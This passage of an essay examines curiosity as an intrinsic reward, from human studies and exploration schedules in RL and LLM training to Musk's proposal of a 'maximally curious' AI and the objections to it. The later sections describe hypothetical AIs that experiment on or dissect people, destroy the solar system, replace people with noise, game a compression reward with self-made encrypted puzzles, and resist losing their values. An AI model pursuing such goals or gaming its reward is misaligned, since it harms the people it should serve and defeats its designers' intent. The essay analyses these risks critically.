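and the agent should study whatever makes this largest. Dubey and Griffiths propose that human curiosity roughly tracks this quantity. Since e^(−γh) equals 1 − c, curiosity depends on how likely the agent is to need the knowledge, how fast it can learn and how much it has left to learn.

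The formula gives the exact rate at which interest should fall. If γ is 0.1, curiosity halves every seven exposures, and if γ is 0.01, it halves every 69. If the agent is equally likely to need either of two subjects with these values, the easier one (γ = 0.1) starts out ten times as attractive, but the harder one overtakes it after about 23 exposures.

In this model, an agent should not be curious about the next frame of true static, because it can't learn to predict it however long it watches, so γ is zero. Its curiosity about what causes static should start high and then collapse, because a single lesson can settle that question. If the agent will never meet another television, it has no reason to be curious about either the next frame or the cause.

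Psychologists have disagreed about whether people are most curious about what is entirely new or what they half understand. Dubey and Griffiths argue that the answer depends on the environment. If past exposure doesn't predict what will come up again, curiosity is highest for things the agent has never met. If the things it has met often are the ones most likely to come up again, p rises in proportion to h, and curiosity is proportional to γh × e^(−γh). Curiosity is then zero for something entirely new and peaks when h = 1/γ, at a confidence of 63%. Their example is a person in San Francisco who cares about the local weather but not the weather in Kakamega, until a new job means moving to Kakamega.

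To test this, they showed people 40 trivia questions and asked how confident they were of each answer. The participants could then reveal any answer by waiting an extra ten seconds, and later took a quiz on ten of the questions. Before revealing answers, some were told that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about. They were most likely to reveal an answer when they were moderately confident of it. Others were told that the quiz questions would be chosen at random, and they revealed more answers the less confident they were.

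A second experiment used three games in which players had to discover sequences of one, three or six key presses. After four guesses at each game, people spent most of their 30 practice guesses on the three-press game. After eight guesses at each, they spent most of them on the six-press game. People with only four early guesses at each game also spent most of their practice on the six-press game if they knew that it had an 80% chance of deciding their bonus.

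The quiz paid eight cents per correct answer and the last game paid 25 cents, so people who wanted only the money had reason to behave the same way. Dubey and Griffiths accept this, because they count any search for information as curiosity, whatever the motive. Their results are good evidence that people search sensibly for useful information, but weaker evidence about interest that serves no further purpose, which is the kind of interest the agent has in static.

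### When the question has an answer

Some curiosity should stop as soon as it is satisfied, rather than fade gradually. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes "specific curiosity", the desire for a particular piece of information, and lists ceasing when satisfied as one of its properties. An animal that gets food from a lever will press it again, but a reader who has found out how the hero escaped doesn't reread the page to learn it again.

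Ady and colleagues also insist that the situation that raises a question can't be the one that answers it, since otherwise there would have been no question. They think many designs for curious machines fail to distinguish the two situations. Static raises the question of what causes it, but the answer isn't on the screen. An agent with specific curiosity would therefore turn away from the television while still curious, to try the antenna or ask somebody, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching.

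An agent that loses interest as soon as it knows the cause may still need several observations to find it. A person who wonders whether their own step made a floorboard creak may have to step on it several times before they are sure.

There is little direct evidence that human curiosity stops in this way. Ady and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who had seen a blurred picture reported less curiosity if they then saw the clear version. In another, people who had been curious about one trivia answer were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first. Curiosity in the second experiment seems more like a mood than something that ends when a question is answered, but Ady and colleagues suggest that the first curiosity had ended and left people ready to become curious about something else.

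An answer can also raise a new question. Learning that radio waves cause static could make an agent wonder where the waves come from. Ady and colleagues built a simple simulated agent that learned to return to places where questions had come up before. An agent like this might come back to the television even if it never asked about radio waves again.

### When interest should return

Knowledge of a changing world goes out of date. Suppose a television shows static today, and each day there is a 1% chance that a station starts broadcasting on the channel. Once it starts, it stays on. By looking at the screen, the agent learns whether the station is on, so the value of a look, in bits, is the agent's uncertainty about this beforehand.

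| Days since the agent last saw static | Chance that the station is on | Value of a look (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.45 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.57 |

The value of looking rises for more than two months, then falls as the agent becomes surer that the station has started. Looking every day for ten days would yield 0.77 bits on average but could take ten looks, while a single look on the tenth day would yield more than half as much. If the agent could always learn 0.3 bits by doing something else, it should check again on the sixth day. If it finds the station on, it never needs to check again.

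Knowing the cause helps sustain this interest. An agent that knows a station's signal replaces the static has a reason to check the screen again, which it would lack if it thought the static was permanent.

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, show what can happen to agents whose interest doesn't return. They simulated agents, each with one of six intrinsic rewards, in 100-state environments made of corridors and rooms. In one set of environments, one room was easy to enter and hard to leave, one had many exits, one moved the agent partly at random and one was ordinary. The table shows where each agent tended to go in the long run.

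| What the agent was rewarded for | Where it tended to go |
|---|---|
| Newness | Everywhere, almost evenly |
| Surprise | The random room |
| Information gain | Wherever chance took it, often the room that was hard to leave |
| Empowerment | The room with many exits, once it knew the whole map |
| Surprise combined with varied actions | Mostly the random room |
| Rarely visited and hard-to-reach places | Almost everywhere, but more slowly than the agent rewarded for newness |

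Before it had learned the map, the agent rewarded for empowerment mostly stayed in places it had already explored, because it predicted that it would have no control anywhere else.

The researchers then compared the rewards in 135 kinds of environment. Information gain was best on average for discovering every state and learning an accurate map, and it was also best for finding an extrinsic reward present from the start. But when a reward appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps, the agents rewarded for newness found it fastest. The information-gain agents had already learned the map, so they had little reason to explore the environment again.

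Information gain may still be a suitable reward for a changing world. These agents gave old and recent observations equal weight, which makes sense only if the environment never changes. An agent that allowed for change would gain information by checking old places, as it does with the television station. A newness reward gets the same result more crudely, but the designer doesn't need to know what might change. Gruaz and colleagues found that a mixture of the two rewards came close to the best single reward in nearly every test.

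### Fading the whole drive

A designer might also want to weaken curiosity about everything as an agent matures. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has said that someone building a humanlike AI purely for its abilities, without regard to safety, would give it innate boredom in "childhood" and let the drive fade gradually to zero. By then the AI would have learned strategies that serve the same purpose as boredom more flexibly. Byrnes compares this to a chess program, which doesn't need an innate drive to protect its queen because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. People can also seek information without curiosity, such as when they read a dull book because it will help them do something they care about.

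A reader objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might not notice, for example, a fire hose in a burning house. Byrnes replied that if people could see that the AI was failing to update its decisions, a sufficiently intelligent AI would see it too and correct itself.

That reply works only for failures that somebody can see. An agent that never looks may show no sign that it has missed anything, like the card-playing agent that kept refusing a card after the card had become good again. The chess comparison also makes the proposal look a little better than it should, since a chess program plays enormous numbers of games under rules that never change. Byrnes is probably right that a capable enough AI could do without the drive. But it's much harder to tell when an AI has become capable enough, and fading the drive too early could prevent it from ever getting there.

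Gwern suggests that some systems may not need a curiosity drive even at the start, because they can learn from records of human exploration, including many years of video of people doing foolish things. A system trained this way might look curious without valuing information for its own sake. A reader of *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly described curiosity as one more ability that training can produce.

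Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the idea in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, where they argue that a mind can investigate things by estimating how useful the information would be, without enjoying discovery. One objection is that nobody can estimate the value of a discovery they don't foresee, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. They answer that a mind could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and adopt a policy based on them. For example, it might always investigate strange noises, but investigate odd patches of soil only when that took little effort.

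Byrnes's AI would go on exploring after its drive had faded. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an AI that stops exploring. Their imaginary superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When it no longer expects any worthwhile improvement, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. It doesn't care that a human would be bored, though it knows this.

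A small version shows how long the exploring should last. Suppose each new kind of cheesecake scores between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the eater can always return to the best kind so far, which scores b. Trying a new kind costs b − ½ on average at this meal, if b is above ½. It also raises the best score by (1 − b)²/2 on average, which benefits each of the R meals still to come. The eater should therefore try something new as long as

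R × (1 − b)²/2 > b − ½.

Exploration is worth less as the end approaches, because the agent has less time to use what it finds. With ten meals left, it should settle for a cheesecake that scores about 0.77. With 100 left, it should hold out for 0.91, and with a million, for 0.999.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their cheesecake example works only if tastiness is hard to work out in advance but stable once the eater has learned it, and if the eater doesn't already dislike repetition. They don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake. If recipes or tastes could change, the eater should occasionally experiment again, for the same reason that the television viewer should look back at the screen. The example is about agents that explore in order to get something else. An agent rewarded for newness doesn't meet the condition about repetition, because repetition lowers its reward.

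### How designers fade curiosity in practice

The usual method is to shrink β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, as training goes on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this option but adds that a good intrinsic reward should fade to zero by itself once the agent understands its surroundings.

Designers now face the same choice with language models. In one common kind of training, a model writes answers to math problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration here comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks its words, and some researchers add rewards for novelty or curiosity. Without enough exploration, the model can settle on one approach too early.

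In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answers to which it had assigned a low probability. They capped this bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that the model couldn't gain from strange wrong answers. They compared several ways of changing the bonus's weight over time. The table gives the average score on four sets of math problems.

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
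|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve, slowly at first | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

Keeping the bonus at full strength was no better on average than having none, and the model's behaviour never settled. Dai and colleagues conclude that exploration should be strong early and then stop, and that gentler schedules weaken exploration too soon. They give one score per schedule and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so the half-point advantage of the straight-line schedule could easily be chance.

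*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about abrupt changes. It varied a setting that controls how much the training favours risk, which is related to exploration but isn't a curiosity bonus. Straight-line and cosine schedules gave nearly the same results, and both beat a two-stage schedule on all four sets of problems, regardless of how many attempts the model had. The setting halved, from 1.5 to 0.75, while the abrupt schedule in Dai and colleagues' experiment removed the bonus completely. The two results may not conflict, but they don't support a general rule about the best shape for a schedule.

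Other designers never let the drive reach zero. *PEAR* (2026) trains a model that handles both pictures and text, and lowers the weight on exploration from 1.0 to 0.1 along a cosine curve over 202 steps. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a cosine curve with a floor. Its language models search for better solutions to open problems and keep learning from each attempt. A small world model predicts how the language model's internal state will change with each word. When the language model picks a word other than its most likely one, the world model's prediction error sets the curiosity bonus.

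With this bonus, the average result improved on five of six mathematical tasks and tied on the sixth. The largest gain was 18.3%, on a problem about matrices. But when Feng and colleagues raised the starting weight to 0.8, results on some tasks were worse than with no curiosity. They varied the starting weight but not the schedule, so their results don't show whether the fading helped. The schedule matters a good deal in their design because the program rescales the world model's errors in every round, so the bonus doesn't shrink just because the world model has improved.

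*Count Counts* (2025) relies more on the bonus itself to decline, since its reward for unfamiliar lines of reasoning shrinks gradually over training. The program keeps only the strongest signals in each answer, always in the same proportion, so nobody has to adjust a threshold as the signals weaken.

Training can also switch curiosity on and off. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) alternates between exploration rounds, which use a novelty bonus, and rounds that only improve the model's answers. With the same computing budget, several rounds did better than one. This is some evidence against a single long decline in curiosity, at least for a model that can start each round from what it found in the last.

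### When prediction error falls for the wrong reason

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *What You Think is What You See* that the world model's error can disappear too soon, even though a bonus that follows this error seems to need no schedule. Their agent looks at a picture, describes in words what it expects to see next and then acts. A small network translates the description into the form the agent's visual system uses, and the mismatch with the next picture is the intrinsic reward.

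The small network quickly learned to match superficial features of the pictures, so the reward faded and the agent stopped exploring, although it had much left to learn. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". To counter it, their program gives the small network new random weights whenever the error stops changing, while the visual system keeps what it has learned. The error then jumps, and the agent goes back to familiar situations and learns finer details.

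In the paper's plots, success rates rose after each reset. Agents without resets learned well at first but did worse later in training. On the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the success rate was 85% with the complete method and 79% with the same training without curiosity.

Resets would be a poor remedy for an agent watching static, because each one would also make the network's error on the static jump, and the agent would have to lose interest again.

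### Time, exposure, error or knowledge

A schedule based on time is easy to run and suits training with a fixed end, when late discoveries have little time to be useful. But it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. On a cosine schedule without a floor, an agent that first sees a television nine tenths of the way through training gets only 2.4% of the original bonus, however much it could learn from it. If it sees one on the first day, it gets the full bonus even for pure noise.

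Counting exposures solves that problem, because interest in each thing starts when the agent first meets it. But hard subjects then become boring as fast as easy ones. Under a 1/√N rule, the bonus falls to a tenth by the hundredth exposure. If γ is 0.001, the agent's confidence at that point is only about 10% by Dubey and Griffiths's formula, so it has lost 90% of its interest with about 90% of the subject still to learn. Counting exact frames on a large screen of static, however, never reduces interest.

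Prediction error is closer to what matters, but it can stay high when there is nothing to learn, as with static. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it fell while there was plenty to learn.

Reducing an agent's interest as it learns what causes the static comes closest to the thought experiment. This works well for the question of what causes the static, but if the designer lets that answer lower the agent's interest in the whole television, the agent will miss a station that starts broadcasting next month. Understanding is also harder to measure than exposures or errors, which a program can measure directly. Somebody has to test what the agent can do with the explanation.

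## Would an AI whose goal was curiosity stay interested in people?

An AI that cared only about satisfying its curiosity would probably find people interesting for a while. It would eventually move on if understanding people ended its interest, but if nothing could end its interest, it might like static better than people. Even a lasting interest wouldn't necessarily keep people safe, because scientists often harm the animals they study.

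### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said its AI should be "maximally curious". In remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use and because he feared that such an AI could easily flip to doing the opposite.

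Musk still makes much the same case. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that mission must be curious and exist, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to see how humanity develops, so it would help humanity continue. Musk called this a matter of probability, not certainty. But he thinks it would be foolish to expect people to control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things, so a great deal depends on what those machines value.

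Musk repeated the argument in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks an AI that is curious about life may prefer to see humanity develop and settle other planets. InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, adds that Musk expects a superintelligence to leave us alone, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle.

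These two arguments don't fit together well. Most people leave chimpanzees alone because they aren't very interested in them, and many of the chimpanzees that did interest people ended up in laboratories and zoos.

### Learning about people and moving on

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that an AI's interest in human flourishing would last. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might similarly let people flourish only until it had learned what flourishing looks like.

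An agent rewarded for information gain would lose interest in static once it knew what caused it, and people would hold its attention longer only because there is more to learn about them. Suppose human behaviour has a billion separate tendencies, each as simple as the bias of one pixel, and the agent observes them all once a second. It gains about 280 million bits of information in the first second. After a year, it gains only about 23 bits per second, less than it would get from its first look at 100 pixels it knew nothing about.

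The AI could reach this point without being able to predict what any particular person will do next. If it knew the odds of everything a person might do, people would still surprise it, but it would have little left to learn from them.

Studying people also doesn't require preserving them. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. He suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on. If crude simulations took less computing power, it might use those, with simulated people as simple as the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

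For many questions, a few thousand people would be plenty. Opinion pollsters often question about a thousand, which is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points. Studying the other eight billion would make such estimates more precise but would seldom change what the AI believed.

To see how people naturally live, a researcher has to leave them alone, as a field biologist does with wild animals. But watching can't always separate one cause from another, which is why an agent rewarded for information gain would want to unplug the television's antenna. The equivalent with people is an experiment on them. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise suggests that the AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

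Fortune (2023) made a similar point in its report on Musk's plan, citing the 1967 short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. The supercomputer in that story stays interested in people, but it destroys all of humanity except for five, whom it keeps alive to torture.

Patel put the difficulty to Musk more gently, saying that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that an AI "with the right values" would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, not to forget it. Here Musk is no longer relying on curiosity, because he is adding a separate instruction to look after people.

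### Noise and other rivals

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. Training can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would lead to the same actions. An AI that explores ruins in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left there to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then stop people from having children, because new people would complicate the world without being anything it wanted to know about.

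In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to Musk's current wording. If an AI wants to understand the universe, and that includes knowing where humanity will go, the easiest way to know is to make sure humanity goes nowhere. An agent with a perfect transmitter similarly removes its uncertainty about a television by deciding what the screen will show.

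The AI might also have learned to measure interest by complexity or surprise. Alexander writes that people are more complex than moon rocks but less complex than random noise. An AI with this measure might behave well throughout training and later want to replace people with noise.

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people does something every second that surprises the AI by 10 bits. Together they supply 80 billion bits a second. A black-and-white screen with a million random pixels, refreshed 30 times a second, supplies 30 million, so about 2,700 untuned televisions would surprise the AI as much as all of humanity.

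Alexander admits that noise is an exaggerated example, but he suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would score something people find very boring above anything they find interesting. For an agent rewarded for surprise, that thing is static. Designers can avoid this by rewarding learning instead, but an agent rewarded for learning loses interest in whatever it understands, which could include people. Curiosity alone would keep people safe only if the AI lost interest in static but never in people, and none of the usual curiosity rewards works that way.

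Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that they are at least more interesting than rocks. He added that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all of them identical, and would lose the information that humanity holds. Mowshowitz asks why the robots would have to be identical, since an AI that cared about variety could make them different. He also objects to the comparison with rocks, because an AI trying to make the universe as interesting as possible would compare people with the most interesting alternative.

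This objection is convincing if the AI is a maximiser. Musk's point about what the AI would give up still has some force for an AI with milder ambitions. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so such an AI could leave it alone and lose very little of what it could use.

### An AI that sets itself puzzles

Schmidhuber's compression progress rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. It looks like a way to avoid static without losing what people value in curiosity. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI. He expected it to lead an AI to do science, try to understand the universe and create art. The proposal has some merit, because a physicist who explains many observations with one equation has compressed them, and a screen of noise can't be compressed.

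Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the questions after the talk. He suggested that the AI would build machines that choose random secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, and reveal the keys to the AI.

Suppose a machine encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like static, so the AI's record takes up a million bits. When the machine reveals the key, the AI can replace the record with the key, a note that the original was all zeros and a short decryption program. The record shrinks to a few thousand bits at most, and the AI receives a reward of nearly a million. The reward for the next puzzle is slightly larger, because the AI already has the program. The machine has to choose the key, because an AI that chose the key itself could compress the stream from the start and would make no progress.

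The AI wouldn't get bored with this, even if it could foresee every step, because the reward depends on how much the record shrinks, not on whether the shrinking is surprising. It would also learn nothing it could use elsewhere, since each key explains one stream that a machine produced just for that key to explain.

Yudkowsky made a broader case against simple goals for advanced AI in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which appeared in a conference volume that Schmidhuber co-edited.

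Schmidhuber's supporters could try to repair the reward by counting only what the AI learns about how the world works, as the Kullback–Leibler agent does. If that agent already knew how the machines worked and treated each key as a matter of chance, revealing a key would earn it nothing. That would deal with the puzzles but bring back Alexander's worry, because this agent would also lose interest in people once it knew how they worked.

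The table shows how each kind of curiosity might go wrong for people.

| What the AI seeks | Does static hold its interest? | What it might prefer to people |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Yes | Static |
| Newness, counted frame by frame | Yes, on a large screen | Any stream of pictures that never repeats |
| Information gain | No | Anything it understands less well |
| Compression progress | No | Encrypted puzzles |
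| Empowerment | Only if it can set the dots | Machines it can control completely |

### Would a capable AI be curious at all?

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argue on the website If Anyone Builds It that a highly capable AI would investigate a great deal but might not be curious in the way Musk hopes. They are answering people who expect that a superintelligence would share human feelings such as curiosity and a love of beauty, because those feelings are useful, and would therefore treat us well.

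In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: enjoying discovery for its own sake, an evolved drive to investigate what is strange, and behavior that helps them understand the world, such as noticing when they are confused and following it up. An effective AI needs that behavior, but it could behave that way because it has calculated that the information will be useful. So the usefulness of curiosity doesn't show that an AI would value discovery, let alone value people as something to discover. Soares adds in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

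An AI without a curiosity drive would also have no reason to give itself one. Soares and Yudkowsky compare adding one to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You open car doors to get somewhere, and the pill wouldn't help with that. It might even stop you from leaving, because you'd want to keep opening and closing the door.

They go further and suggest that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation that wouldn't distract it with useless puzzle games. Human curiosity is not well aimed. For a long time, people were satisfied that lightning came from an angry Thor, and students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains it.

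But the suggestion applies only to an AI that values curiosity as a means to other goals. Soares and Yudkowsky argue on the same page that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI that valued discovery above all else would refuse to stop valuing it, because it would then discover less. If Musk could build such an AI, it would probably stay curious, and the problem would be what it was curious about.

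One reader of Soares's post expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. The reader wrote that a superintelligence may be able to find useful information by planning, but it has to become intelligent first, and a drive to explore helps it learn when other rewards are rare. Gwern argued in reply to the same post that curiosity appears only when an agent's circumstances make it worthwhile. A plant can't act on what it learns, so it has no use for curiosity. A large group of robots that share what they learn might not need it either. Each robot could stick to a single theory until the theory succeeded or failed, and the group would learn from the results without any robot being curious.

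Soares and Yudkowsky allow for this disagreement. They say a superintelligence would most likely end up with a pure calculation, but that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

### A competing motive

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training but bad for alignment, meaning it makes an AI less likely to want what its designers want. A reader disagreed, arguing that an AI rescuing someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every option.

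Byrnes replied that this example is about ability, while alignment is about whether the AI is trying to save anyone. He doesn't want an AI that cares about his welfare but is torn about rescuing him because it is also "really curious how people behave when they're on fire".

The formula for total reward shows when the two motives would conflict. Suppose the AI values rescuing a person at 100 points, expects to learn 20 bits by watching the fire instead, and gives each bit a weight of β. It will rescue the person if β is less than 5. Understanding eventually removes the conflict, because the AI would learn little from watching its hundredth fire, but it might not rescue people from the first few. If the AI were rewarded for surprise instead of learning, the temptation to watch might never go away.

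Byrnes's argument is strongest against curiosity as a separate goal. Another reader in the same discussion distinguished such a goal from an AI's curiosity about what it ought to value. An AI that wasn't sure what people wanted would have a reason to ask them, and to ask again as their wishes changed. This interest in people would be useful to them, but it comes from wanting to do what they want.

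### Could people be an endless subject?

Perhaps the AI would never finish learning about people. The calculation with a billion tendencies assumed that the tendencies stay the same, but people have children, invent things and change their minds, partly in response to what they have learned about themselves. Knowledge of them goes out of date, so an AI rewarded for learning would have reason to keep studying them. This is the most charitable reading of Musk's claim that an AI would want to see how humanity develops.

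A curious AI would also have a good reason not to destroy what it studies. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and work from the scans. But a scan contains only what its makers thought to record. An AI that expected to have new questions in a thousand years would be taking a risk by destroying its only source of answers, especially if it knew of no other civilisation to study.

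These arguments make it more likely that a curious AI would keep some people alive, but they give it much less reason to keep eight billion alive or to make any of them happy. An endless subject also isn't necessarily the most interesting one, and the AI could study mathematics, which is also endless, without any people. It may need to look at a changing subject only occasionally, as with the television that might start receiving a station.

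### Curiosity as one value among several

A more promising reply is that an AI's safety doesn't have to depend on curiosity alone. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole plan for safety. Musk often names other values too. Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* summarises a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in which he listed those three values. In a quotation collected by Quotewise, he says that truth will keep an AI sane, curiosity will "foster humanity", and a sense of beauty will make the future great.

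Adding truth and beauty to the AI's goals wouldn't protect people much more. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so a mind can seek the truth about physics while serving terrible ends. Musk replied that those physicists were trapped in their systems. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't explain why seeking the truth would make an AI care about people. An AI with a sense of beauty could just as easily prefer a world without people.

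An AI that also valued people's welfare would be safer, provided that its curiosity couldn't outweigh that value. If the AI adds the two together, enough static will outweigh any fixed concern for people, because the bits keep accumulating. A cap like the one Dai and colleagues put on their language model's curiosity bonus would prevent this. The AI could then spend its spare time on whatever made it curious, but curiosity wouldn't stop it from rescuing somebody from a fire.

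Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If curiosity were its basic goal, nobody could count on it to obey. Musk doubts that anyone could control a far more intelligent machine, and that doubt applies to this plan too. But Alexander recommends the plan for present systems and would put off choosing a permanent goal until people have better advice.

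Musk has also suggested a goal that doesn't depend on whether people are interesting. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview released on December 1, 2026, summarises his idea that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This resembles empowerment, except that the AI would increase people's control over their surroundings rather than its own. An AI with this goal would have a reason to protect even people it understood completely. Its designers would still have to define freedom well enough for training to instil it, and an AI that maximised the total might take freedom from some people to give more to others.
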